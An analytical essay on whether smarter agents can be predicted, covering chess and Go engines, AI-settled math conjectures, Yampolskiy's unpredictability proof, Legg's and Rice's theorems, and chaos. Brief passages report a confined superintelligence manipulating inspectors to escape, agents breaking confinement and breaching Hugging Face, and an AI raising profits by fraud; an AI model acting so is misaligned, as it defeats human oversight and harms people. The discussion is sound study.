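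He proposes valuing each position on the assumption that the opponent has deliberately allowed it to arise. But this value depends on what else the opponent could have played at every earlier point, so calculating it exactly would mean searching the whole game, and a player who could do that would not need to guess at the opponent's reasons. Ngo thinks it more promising to start from positions that a weaker player can judge reliably. If you can see a checkmate in one move, your opponent has most likely blundered. Your initial credence that the opponent's move was sound might then be one in a million instead of the table's 5%, and even Deep Blue's reputation would raise it only to about one in 11,000. Ngo does not yet have a precise definition of a reliable judgement, so this is still a research proposal.

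Strong programs also make odd moves that reflect no deep strategy. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained neural networks to imitate the chess engine Stockfish without searching ahead. In one game against a human, a network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. It sorted moves into bands by their chance of winning, and both moves fell into the top band, so its scoring did not favor the faster one. Networks of this kind can switch between plans in a winning position and occasionally fail to win.

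### The Elo example

Chess players measure skill with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 750 points, the expected score is about 0.987. If no games were drawn, the stronger player would win 98.7% of the games, and the forecaster would have only about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the result. If the stronger player never lost, then with the same score it would win about 97.4% and draw the rest.

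Suppose the forecaster also tries to predict each of the stronger player's moves and is right half the time. If success on one move does not affect success on the next, the chance of predicting all 40 moves in a game is 0.5⁴⁰, or roughly one in a trillion. The forecaster therefore has at least 40 bits of uncertainty about the moves, some 400 times as much as about the result.

The 750-point gap is illustrative and doesn't describe any particular person and engine. Ratings are comparable only among players with enough opponents in common, and humans and engines mostly play in separate pools. On the chess site Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues' strongest network was rated 2895 against humans but 2299 against other programs. They suggest that humans may resign lost positions that programs would play on, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. If an error of 600 points meant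 that the true gap was 150 points instead of 750, the expected score would fall from 0.987 to about 0.70.

Deep Blue's match with Kasparov was much less predictable than the example might suggest. Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½, which corresponds to a gap of about 58 Elo points, and Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. Although anybody could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat an amateur, nobody had good grounds for being nearly certain that it would beat the world champion.

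### How well people and programs predict stronger players

Ruoss and colleagues tested how often small networks, weaker than the chess engine Stockfish, could name its preferred move in positions from games between humans. The networks succeeded in about 57% to 63% of positions, depending on their training. Blind guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, since a position has roughly 30 legal moves on average. The scores may slightly understate the networks' ability, because when several moves were equally good, the researchers arbitrarily counted only one as correct.

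Even at 63% accuracy per move, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row is only about one in 100 million. A predictor can also agree with a stronger player on most moves and still lose almost every game, because a few bad moves are enough to lose. In a tournament among programs, a network of the same size, trained on more games, earned a rating of 2025, compared with 2711 for Stockfish. By the Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 0.98 points per game against it.

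It is also hard to predict weaker players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the choices of Stockfish and another engine, Leela, with the moves of human players at various levels. No version of either engine matched the humans in more than 46% of positions at any level. Maia, a family of networks trained on human games, did better, and its worst result was about as good as the other engines' best. Adding the search that makes a chess program stronger made it worse at predicting humans. Part of the difficulty of predicting another mind therefore comes from its being different, whichever of the two is cleverer. (Two people in the same position often choose different moves, which limits how well any program can do.)

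The best human players can improve at predicting a machine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) worked with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for ideas in its network that did not appear in human games and turned them into puzzles. Four leading grandmasters chose a move in each puzzle, studied AlphaZero's calculations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Depending on the grandmaster, they matched AlphaZero's choice in 0% to 38% of the first puzzles and 42% to 58% of the new ones.

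We can't infer much about ordinary positions from these figures, because the researchers chose complex, unfamiliar puzzles. Each grandmaster also saw only 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage, so the smallest improvement, from 38% to 44%, amounts to a single puzzle. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles in the last stage. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it. Still, the results suggest that some of an engine's unpredictability comes from unfamiliar ideas that people can learn.

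The most famous surprise of this kind came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. In an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, the professional player Fan Hui explains that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose that move. The move therefore carried about 13 bits of surprise for a forecaster who expected AlphaGo to play like a human expert.

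That probability was an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo had learned how humans play from thousands of expert games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. So it could give the move a tiny probability and still rate it the best available. The figure doesn't show that the move was unlikely for AlphaGo, or that someone with a copy of the program couldn't have predicted it.

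AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1. But not every surprising move from a stronger player is brilliant, and observers could not always tell which of AlphaGo's were. After the match, Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that an early move in the fifth game had looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo had lost the fourth game. Its match victory was also harder to predict than it now seems, because its public record against professionals was only a 5–0 win over Fan Hui, a much weaker player than Lee.

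### When the result is predictable

To predict that Deep Blue will beat an amateur, a forecaster needs to know that it is trying to win, that the rules will stay the same, and that it is much stronger than the amateur. A superintelligence would have a large advantage in skill by definition. It is much less clear that anyone would know its goal, and the real world has no fixed rules limiting each side to a few dozen legal moves.

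Suppose a very strong player may secretly be trying to lose. If you think it is equally likely to be trying to win or lose, and it can lose whenever it wants, its expected score falls from 0.987 to about 0.49, and the result is almost as uncertain as a coin toss. A stronger player would not make the result easier to predict, because extra skill makes it better at reaching whichever result it wants. In an open setting with an unknown goal, the forecaster therefore loses most of the advantage that Vingean uncertainty offers, except for results that would be useful for almost any goal.

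Fixed rules also help, because a chess player cannot add pieces to the board or redefine checkmate. A forecaster who knows the rules therefore has a complete list of the ways a game can end. Outside chess, an agent may bring about a result the forecaster never thought to list. For example, we might know that a company's AI system has the goal of raising profits, and correctly predict that profits will rise, without considering that it might raise them by fraud.

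The pattern also fails in games that are too simple. Arbital notes that in a very simple, closed domain we may already know the best way to play, which leaves no room for superhuman play. In noughts and crosses, two competent players always draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. Its exact moves might still be hard to guess, but its intelligence wouldn't be the reason. All nine opening squares lead to a draw with best play, so a perfect player could choose any of them.

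### A mathematical question that AI settled

Mathematics offers a test outside games, since the goal, a correct proof, is known and the rules of logic do not change. In October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had introduced in 1999. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the hypothesis in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logical puzzle with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to determine whether some choice of values meets every condition.

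Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c greater than zero. Researchers relied on it to show that many other problems were hard. OpenAI's model found a method whose running time is 2 to a power proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), apart from a much smaller factor. This fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. The computer proof-checker Lean verified a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

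Experts had not known which way such questions would go. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow listed a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis alongside the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate solutions to certain problems. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident in these assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, OpenAI's model proved the unique games conjecture in a set of results that Fortnow described in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Within three weeks, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had disproved the stronger version too.

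Someone who expected a strong solver to settle these questions could therefore have been right without knowing either answer. They would have been ignorant of a mathematical fact, not of the solver's aims. Similarly, someone who multiplies two large numbers on a calculator can be confident that the answer will be correct without knowing what it will be. Anthropic's model also refuted the hypothesis, and Samoilova (2026), writing in Russian for the science magazine *N + 1*, reported that the two companies' systems had reached the result independently. Any solver that reasoned correctly and reached an answer would have had to give the same one.

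A forecaster could still have done better by considering how hard the hypothesis would be to prove or refute, as well as how likely it was to be true. A proof would also have settled the P versus NP problem, the most famous question in the field, by showing that no fast method exists for a large family of puzzles that includes 3-SAT. A refutation required only one faster method. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the hypothesis was true, but gave the solver only a 1% chance of proving it if true and a 20% chance of refuting it if false. The chance of a proof would be 0.9%, and the chance of a refutation 2%. If the solver settled the question at all, the forecaster should have expected a refutation with a probability of about 69%.

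Some practical consequences were predictable without knowing whether the hypothesis was true. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method amounts to exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. A company that used 3-SAT programs to plan its deliveries could have forecast that the programs would run no faster the next day.

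It was much harder to predict which problems the solver would manage. Fortnow noted that OpenAI's model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems given to it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he recalled writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and admitted he had not imagined it would find the proofs itself within five years. He had "given up predicting what AI will prove next", though he still thought P versus NP needed new techniques that AI would not find on its own. In December, after AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, he warned in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) against expecting it to settle P versus NP soon. A chess forecaster can compare the players' ratings before a game, but an unsolved problem has no rating, and people often learn how hard it was only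 when somebody solves it.

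## Roman Yampolskiy's proof that a smarter agent cannot be predicted

Deep Blue's designers could not foresee its moves, but a single program does not show that every smarter agent will surprise the people who build it. In 2019 Yampolskiy offered a general proof of his thesis that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" a smarter system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. The thesis still allows people to have a rough idea of what the system will do, guess a few of its actions correctly, or forecast the result. Yampolskiy gave the journal version a narrower subtitle, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

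Because the thesis lets the forecaster know the goals, it concerns inherent unpredictability. Whatever surprise remains is supposed to come from the agent's intelligence.

The proof takes up one paragraph of the paper. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Anyone who can accurately predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
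3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.

The first three lines imply that some person is as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the fourth. Yampolskiy concludes that the supposition is false.

Even if every premise is true, the proof shows only that no one can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, which holds if every forecaster gets at least one wrong. Suppose a forecaster is right 99.9% of the time and the superintelligence makes 10,000 decisions. The forecaster will make about ten mistakes, and the chance of no mistakes is about one in 22,000. Yampolskiy's thesis is true in this case, though most people would call the agent highly predictable.

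### Vinge's Principle as a formal claim

Yampolskiy equates his claim with Vinge's Principle, but Arbital states the principle more carefully, limiting it to domains without perfect play and to people without a machine's help. Arbital's chess example also compares the players only at chess, so foreseeing the program's every move would directly contradict its superiority. Yampolskiy's proof compares overall intelligence, which makes the contradiction less direct. Someone who foresaw all of a superintelligence's chess moves would play chess as well as it does, but might still be much worse at physics.

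Arbital uses the principle mainly to describe a problem in designing agents. An agent that builds a smarter successor, or rewrites its own code, has to approve the new design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. In the mathematics of such agents, the successor's actions appear only inside quantifiers, which are expressions such as "for every". The builder does not try to prove that the successor will take a particular action b. It tries to prove something of this form:

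For every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is acceptable.

For example, a programmer who can't predict any of her chess program's moves can still know that they will all be legal, because the program checks each one against the rules. Arbital calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the standard theory of rational choice has trouble with this because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it also knows exactly which plan its future self will follow. The problem therefore arises only for predictors that cannot work out every consequence, and the existing models of how they might solve it have serious faults. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them without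 a reason can put off a task forever, since they can always do it later. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) adds that no single procedure can certify improvement for every possible change to an agent. But a builder approving one particular successor does not need a universal procedure.

### Matching a decision without matching the mind behind it

A person who can predict a decision in time can presumably also make it. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) proves something similar in game theory. If a rational human has access to an AI's strategy, and the AI cannot read or program the human's mind, then the AI cannot outperform the human in every game. Without access, the human has to rely on a belief about the strategy that may be wrong, and the AI may be superhuman. The human could have access without insight into the AI, for example by finding a printout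 of its strategy.

Someone who can make the same decisions as a smarter agent may not be equally smart. A pupil who copies a classmate's exam gives the same answers without knowing the subject. Similarly, someone who ran a copy of a superintelligence, or worked through its program by hand, would match its output without matching its ability in any ordinary sense.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) considers the objection that predicting an agent may take as much computing power as the agent itself uses. He replies that this cannot stop one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob, because Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob has. As an analogy, he mentions a program that can simulate any n²-step program in about n^2.0001 steps. If n is a trillion, that is about 0.3% more steps, leaving aside fixed overheads. Alice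 therefore does not need to be cleverer than Bob to predict him.

A defender of the proof could answer that the copy makes the prediction, and that the person and the copy together are as smart as the superintelligence. That is fair, but the person still has the forecast. Two practical objections are stronger. The copy needs the same inputs as the original, including events that have not happened yet, and running it may be dangerous. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy argues that anyone who inspects the outputs of a confined system gives it a way to manipulate them, so a superintelligence may escape while people are still testing it. This danger would be a good reason not to run the copy, but it does not show that the copy's forecast would be wrong.

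*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) proves a link between knowing how an agent works and being more intelligent than it. The paper ranks idealised reasoners by how far their knowledge extends into the ordinals, numbers that continue the count beyond infinity. Roughly, if A knows B's code and also knows that B is truthful, then A is more intelligent than B. It follows that no such reasoner can know both things about one at least as intelligent as itself. However, it may still know the code, and a person can see what a superintelligence will do by running a copy of its code, without knowing whether its beliefs are true.

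Many decisions take little intelligence to predict. An agent that wants to leave a building with only one exit will use that exit, however clever the agent is. The predictor can even be far simpler than the agent. Aaronson once wrote a program that guessed which key people would press next as they typed Gs and Hs in any order they liked. It used crude patterns, such as which letter had usually followed GGGH, and was right about 70% of the time.

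These guesses were too unreliable to contradict Yampolskiy's thesis, but they count against a rule of thumb he suggests in his paper, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. Aaronson's program was vastly less intelligent than the people at the keyboard, yet it guessed their keystrokes correctly more than half the time.

It can also be easier to recognise a good decision than to find one. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from their product can be extremely slow. Given a short list of candidate pairs, a forecaster could check each one by multiplying and predict which a superintelligence will give. *Provably safe systems* (2023) relies on a similar asymmetry in proposing that a powerful AI should search for a proof that a system meets its safety specification. People would need to understand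 only the specification and the program that checks the proof.

This method fails when people would not recognise the best option even if they saw it. Yampolskiy's paper discusses this possibility as "strong cognitive uncontainability". An agent might use facts we don't know to form strategies that we could not identify in advance as successful. The paper quotes the argument that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth. The comparison fits poorly with a thesis about intelligence, since people in the twentieth century had better science but much the same brains. It shows that knowledge can make an opponent unpredictable, and a forecaster might acquire that knowledge.

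### Two attempts at repair

*Unpredictability and the increasing difficulty of AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the earlier arguments for unpredictability as "brief and rather informal". It tries to repair the proof by defining intelligence as the ability to act well in many settings, which requires a good model of the environment. More intelligent agents generally have better models, so a less intelligent agent would have to use its worse model to predict behaviour that results from a better one. This is a contradiction, according to the essay.

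According to the essay, the weaker agent could conceivably compensate with a faster or simpler method, but this is implausible in practice because more intelligent agents have usually faced more pressure to be fast and simple too, and artificial neural networks are already much faster than we are. But a proof has to rule out even implausible cases. The argument about models also has a gap, because a model can be worse overall but better on one subject. For example, a secretary may know much less about the world than the professor she works for, yet reliably predict which invitations the professor will decline.

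To avoid these problems, a repaired proof has to compare performance at a particular task. Suppose a superintelligence S scores higher at the task than a person H ever could without a machine and within the time allowed. If H could work out S's decision in every situation under those limits, H could make the same decisions and score as well as S, which contradicts the assumption. H's predictions must therefore sometimes be wrong or late. This argument is sound. The limits on H rule out running a copy of S and calculating slowly by hand. H can still predict the obvious decisions and check answers that someone else proposes, but that won't be enough for the whole task.

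The argument also shows how much H must get wrong. Let q be the probability that H mispredicts S at least once during the task, and let R be the difference between the best and worst possible scores. If H follows the predictions, H does exactly what S would do until one of them fails, and a failure can cost at most R. Therefore:

q ≥ (S's average score − H's best average score) / R

Suppose that against some third player, S averages 0.98 points per game of chess and H can average at most 0.50. Each game is worth between 0 and 1 point, so q is at least 0.48, which means H must mispredict at least one move in at least 48% of S's games. If S makes 40 moves per game, an average error rate of 1.2% per move would be enough. The repaired proof is therefore compatible with H predicting almost 99% of S's moves.

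Making S more intelligent hardly changes this, because the probability q cannot exceed 1, so the proof never requires more than one mistake per game. Actual forecasters do much worse, as the small networks did when predicting Stockfish's moves, but that is an empirical finding that the definition of superintelligence does not guarantee.

### What Yampolskiy concedes

Yampolskiy concedes that forecasts can be better than random and that people may learn to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty". He quotes other researchers' view that we may be able to choose among possible consequences by choosing among possible designs. He also quotes a claim from Arbital that an AI less competent than a human could still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people handle badly.

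Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means "100% safe AI" will never be possible, though people can still aim for safer AI. His proof does not establish this. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but a simple check can prevent it from ever making an illegal one. It may be impossible to write a similar check for harmful actions in the open world, because harm is much harder to define than an illegal move, but showing that would require a separate argument.

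### The claim since 2019

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats Yampolskiy's definition and proof word for word. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), which he wrote with Brcic, is more critical. They list dozens of impossibility results and note whether each has been proved. They mark the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proved but not rigorous, and add the query "definition of superhuman?" because the proof depends on a definition that it never states. They also acknowledge that the proof does not rule out occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient. The repaired proof does not resolve this, because it sets only a minimum number of mistakes and does not show how much harm a mistake would do.

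These doubts are mostly absent from his popular statements. His book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (Yampolskiy, 2024) places the chapter on unpredictability directly after the introduction. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he summarises that chapter as "we cannot predict what a smarter system will do", omitting the words "precisely" and "consistently". When Fridman asks how AI might kill everyone, he objects that he could only describe how he would do it himself. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he compares humans to squirrels, which cannot conceive how we could kill them all because they know nothing of guns or traps.

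Although the squirrels could not predict the method, Yampolskiy is very confident about the result. On The Great Simplification in September 2026, he was asked about his estimate that AI has a more than 99% chance of causing human extinction. He said the figure represents the impossibility of building a superintelligence that people can control, which he compares to a perpetual motion machine. Once an uncontrolled superintelligence exists, he said, it is "a question of time before it decides to do something with us".

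That remark is itself a prediction of what a superintelligence will decide. The 2019 thesis allows such coarse-grained predictions but does not support this one. Knowing only that we cannot foresee an agent's actions would give us no reason to put the chance of extinction at 99% rather than 50% or 5%. Yampolskiy needs a separate argument about such an agent's goals.

In the same interview he recalled a 2012 publication about how AI would escape from any confinement. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their confinement and breached the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, he called those predictions "spot on". The episode shows that someone can foresee a system's escape years ahead without knowing the steps, but it is not a counterexample to his proof because the agents were not superintelligent.

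Yampolskiy gave a better practical argument when the host asked why predictability matters. The developers of a flight-scheduling program can list the mistakes it might make, such as booking a flight that leaves after the traveller needs to arrive, and test for each one. Nobody can write such a list for a system that invents new physics. This argument works without the proof because it requires only that the system's possible actions be too numerous or unfamiliar to list, which could be true of a system less intelligent than its developers.

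Yampolskiy said on the podcast that nobody had yet offered a real counterargument to his claim that control is impossible. Days earlier, the computer scientist Andrew Ng had rejected the idea that imperfect prediction leads to loss of control, though he was not replying to Yampolskiy. InternetUA's *Чи вийде ШІ з-під людського контролю* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes Ng's comparison with aircraft. Nobody can perfectly predict how the wind will move a plane, and early flights killed people, but engineers gradually learned to make flying safe enough. The comparison works for systems whose failures leave people alive to correct them. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which, unlike an aeroplane, might try to prevent engineers from learning from its failures.

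The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, criticises an argument similar in structure to Yampolskiy's. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi had called it purely speculative that machines will soon build machines smarter than us. She argued that nobody can say exactly what operations this would take, because anyone who knew would already have built such a machine. Häggström replies that the argument "proves too much" and compares it with a passage by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, in which a Stone Age forecaster who can foresee the wheel already knows how to build one. Hattiangadi and Yampolskiy both assume that a forecaster must be able to reproduce what she foresees. That is plausible for exact details, such as the steps of a proof or the design of a wheel, but false for broad results, since people could expect AI to settle an open mathematical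 question without being able to settle it themselves.

### Legg's theorem on simple predictors

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a much more rigorous limit on prediction in 2006. His paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that a program that can predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be roughly that complex itself.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. An endless sequence of alternating 0s and 1s has very low complexity, because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the list could reproduce them. Switching programming languages changes these figures by at most a fixed amount.

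Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer can generate. The predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol, with unlimited time and memory. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The theorem states that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity n or less must itself have a complexity greater than n − c, where c is a fixed number. The proof is short:

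1. Take any predictor p, and call its complexity K(p).
2. Write a program that runs p at each step to get its guess, then prints the opposite symbol.
3. This program consists of p and a few extra instructions, so its sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c.
4. The predictor p gets every symbol of that sequence wrong.
5. If p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, this one must be more complex than n. So K(p) + c is greater than n.

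For example, if p is 1,000 bits long and the extra instructions take 50, p fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. Guessing at random does not help p much, because the program can estimate which symbol p is less likely to guess and print that one, leaving p no more accurate than a coin toss. Legg also shows that the limit is nearly exact, because a predictor only slightly more complex than n can learn every sequence of complexity up to n.

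Legg's theorem looks like a precise version of Yampolskiy's claim, with complexity in place of intelligence, but it is about predicting every sequence in a large class. A simple predictor can still succeed on individual sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a sequence of a billion coin tosses followed by endless 0s is very complex, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every term after the tosses.

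Complexity is also very different from intelligence. A recording of a billion coin tosses is complex but cannot do anything, while minimax, which would play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, is a short program. A program can generate the sequence that defeats p by running p and reversing its answers, so if p is unintelligent, that program is hardly more intelligent.

Another of Legg's results suggests that his theorem would not make a real superintelligence unpredictable in principle. One fairly short predictor can learn every sequence that some program can generate within a time limit, reaching the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large n. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and copies the first one that agrees with the sequence so far. 2ⁿ grows so fast that any computer people could use would stay within the limit.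 However, the method is useless to a predictor with limited computing power. After 100 symbols it already needs about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, and it cannot find the right program until it has seen at least as many symbols as that program has bits.

Legg notes that his proof also works for measures of complexity that count computing time. A predictor with a limited number of steps per symbol fails on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate. This result comes closest to Yampolskiy's claim, because it applies to bounded predictors. But it guarantees only that the predictor will fail on some program's output, and a smarter agent with more computing time need not be that program.

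Legg also used his theorem to prove that any consistent formal system rich enough to discuss such predictors has a complexity limit. For any level above that limit, nobody can prove within the system that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. He estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and programming language. People would therefore have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. Someone might have a program that could learn every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits, with only its past successes as evidence that it could.

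## Undecidable programs, chaotic systems and opponents who react to forecasts

Legg's theorem is about programs in general. Writers who argue that a superintelligence must be unpredictable also cite several other general limits. Brcic and Yampolskiy, for example, list Rice's theorem about computer programs and a theorem about rational players alongside the unpredictability of superhuman AI. Other arguments draw on chaos, or on processes that nobody can predict without running them. These limits are real, but a limit supports inherent unpredictability only if it leaves us more uncertain about a superintelligence than about a much simpler agent in the same surroundings.

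### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about the behaviour of programs, meaning the output they give for each input. If some programs have a particular property of behaviour and others lack it, no single method can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the example of adding 1 to a number. Endlessly many programs do this, some in very roundabout ways, and no checker can recognise them all without making a mistake.

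The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that someone nevertheless had a perfect checker for adding 1. They could use it as follows:

1. Take any program A and any input i.
2. Write a new program T that receives a number n, runs A on i, discards the result, and then outputs n + 1.
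3. If A stops on i, T adds 1 to every number it receives. If A runs forever, T never outputs anything.
4. Give T to the checker. If the checker finds that T adds 1, then A stops. If not, A runs forever.

This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist. With small changes, the same argument works for any other property of behaviour.

The theorem does not show that any particular program is unpredictable. Anyone can predict what a one-line program that outputs n + 1 will do. A checker can also be right about millions of programs if it may answer "don't know" about the rest. People who build a system can choose a kind of program that is easy to check. For example, a program with no loops or recursion always stops, and a reader can confirm that it has neither by looking at the code.

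*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no verifier can certify that an advanced AI will behave safely on every possible input. The paper accepts that a verifier can check features of a machine's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, but sets these features aside because safety concerns what a system does. Yet features of the code can guarantee behaviour, as the absence of loops guarantees that a program will stop. Rice's theorem implies that no verifier can correctly sort all possible systems into safe and unsafe, but it might still be possible to certify the one system that a company wants to build. This possibility offers little comfort about current practice, because developers do not build today's AI systems to be easy to check.

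Most forecasts also have a deadline, which removes the undecidability. To find out whether a program will print a certain word within a million steps on a given input, we can run it for a million steps. Real computers have finite memory too, so a program that receives no outside input and uses no randomness must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, an examiner could watch until it did either. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far too many to go through. The difficulty with real machines is therefore that the predictor has limited time, and a program that does nothing useful can be as hard to examine as a highly intelligent one.

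### Processes that allow no shortcut

A twelve-hour clock that shows twelve now will show four in a million hours. Finding this takes one division, because a million divided by twelve leaves a remainder of four. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many natural processes allow no such shortcut. To learn their state after a million steps, a forecaster has to work through every step or do an equally long computation. Wolfram called these processes computationally irreducible, and suggested that this irreducibility is why scientists have such trouble modelling complex systems.

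He studied this idea in cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule sets the new colour for each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, given the right starting row.

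Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, objected that Wolfram's pessimism assumes a forecaster who wants every detail. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked at the row only once every few steps. They then searched for a new rule that always predicted the blocks correctly, and found one for 240 of the 256 automata. The new rule was sometimes as complicated as the old one, so not all of these automata became easy to predict.

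Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but it did become easier to predict. Suppose we group its cells into blocks of three and count a block as black only if all three cells are black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black, so solid black stretches shrink steadily from both ends. A forecaster can work out that a stretch of 1,001 black cells will have 201 left after 400 steps without tracking the apparently random activity around it.

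Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, but the regularity the researchers found in it is much less interesting. The pattern white-black-white-black-white may appear in the starting row, but rule 110 never produces it, so a forecaster can be certain that no later row will contain it. This is a correct prediction about an irreducible process, but it has little use. The researchers failed to coarse-grain 16 automata, including rule 30, and could not tell whether more computing power would have helped. Their longer follow-up, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that the chance of finding a coarse-grained description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger.

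These results show that an irreducible process can be partly predictable, but they do not guarantee that we can predict the part we care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted any grouping that worked, whereas people who worry about superintelligence start with a particular question, such as whether humans will keep any power, and the answer may not follow a simple rule.

Sometimes the outcome we care about is easy to predict even when the details are not. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules of air in an office. Their individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, but their temperature and pressure follow simple laws. What a superintelligence achieves could likewise be easier to predict than how it reasons, since many different trains of thought would lead to the same result. Whether it is depends on the agent's goal and power. Irreducibility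 gives no reason to think that prediction gets harder as agents get cleverer, because it already arises in rule 110, which has no intelligence and fits into a table of eight entries.

### Chaos and the cost of looking further ahead

The paths of the molecules are chaotic, which means that a tiny difference in where they start soon makes a large difference to where they go. If a forecaster's measurement is wrong by a small amount ε, the error after a time t is roughly:

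error = ε × e^(λt)

The number λ (lambda) measures how quickly errors grow. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches δ, it lasts for a time T:

T = ln(δ/ε) / λ

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast grow at a rate of λ = 0.35 per day, doubling about every two days, and that the forecast is useful until its error reaches 3 degrees.

| Error in today's measurement | How long the forecast is useful |
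|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 9.7 days |
| 0.01 degrees | 16.3 days |
| 0.001 degrees | 22.9 days |
| 0.0001 degrees | 29.5 days |

Measuring today's temperature ten times as accurately extends the forecast by less than a week. To forecast a year ahead, we would have to know the temperature to within about 10⁻⁵⁵ degrees, and greater intelligence would not make such a measurement possible.

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence used this kind of limit to argue against the idea of an all-powerful superintelligence. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) quotes at length his argument that uncertainty builds up as a forecaster looks further ahead, and that beyond some point more computing power does not help. Any intelligent agent has to choose its actions by predicting their effects, so a limit on prediction also limits intelligence. Lawrence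 compared this limit to the limit on how precisely a machine tool can cut.

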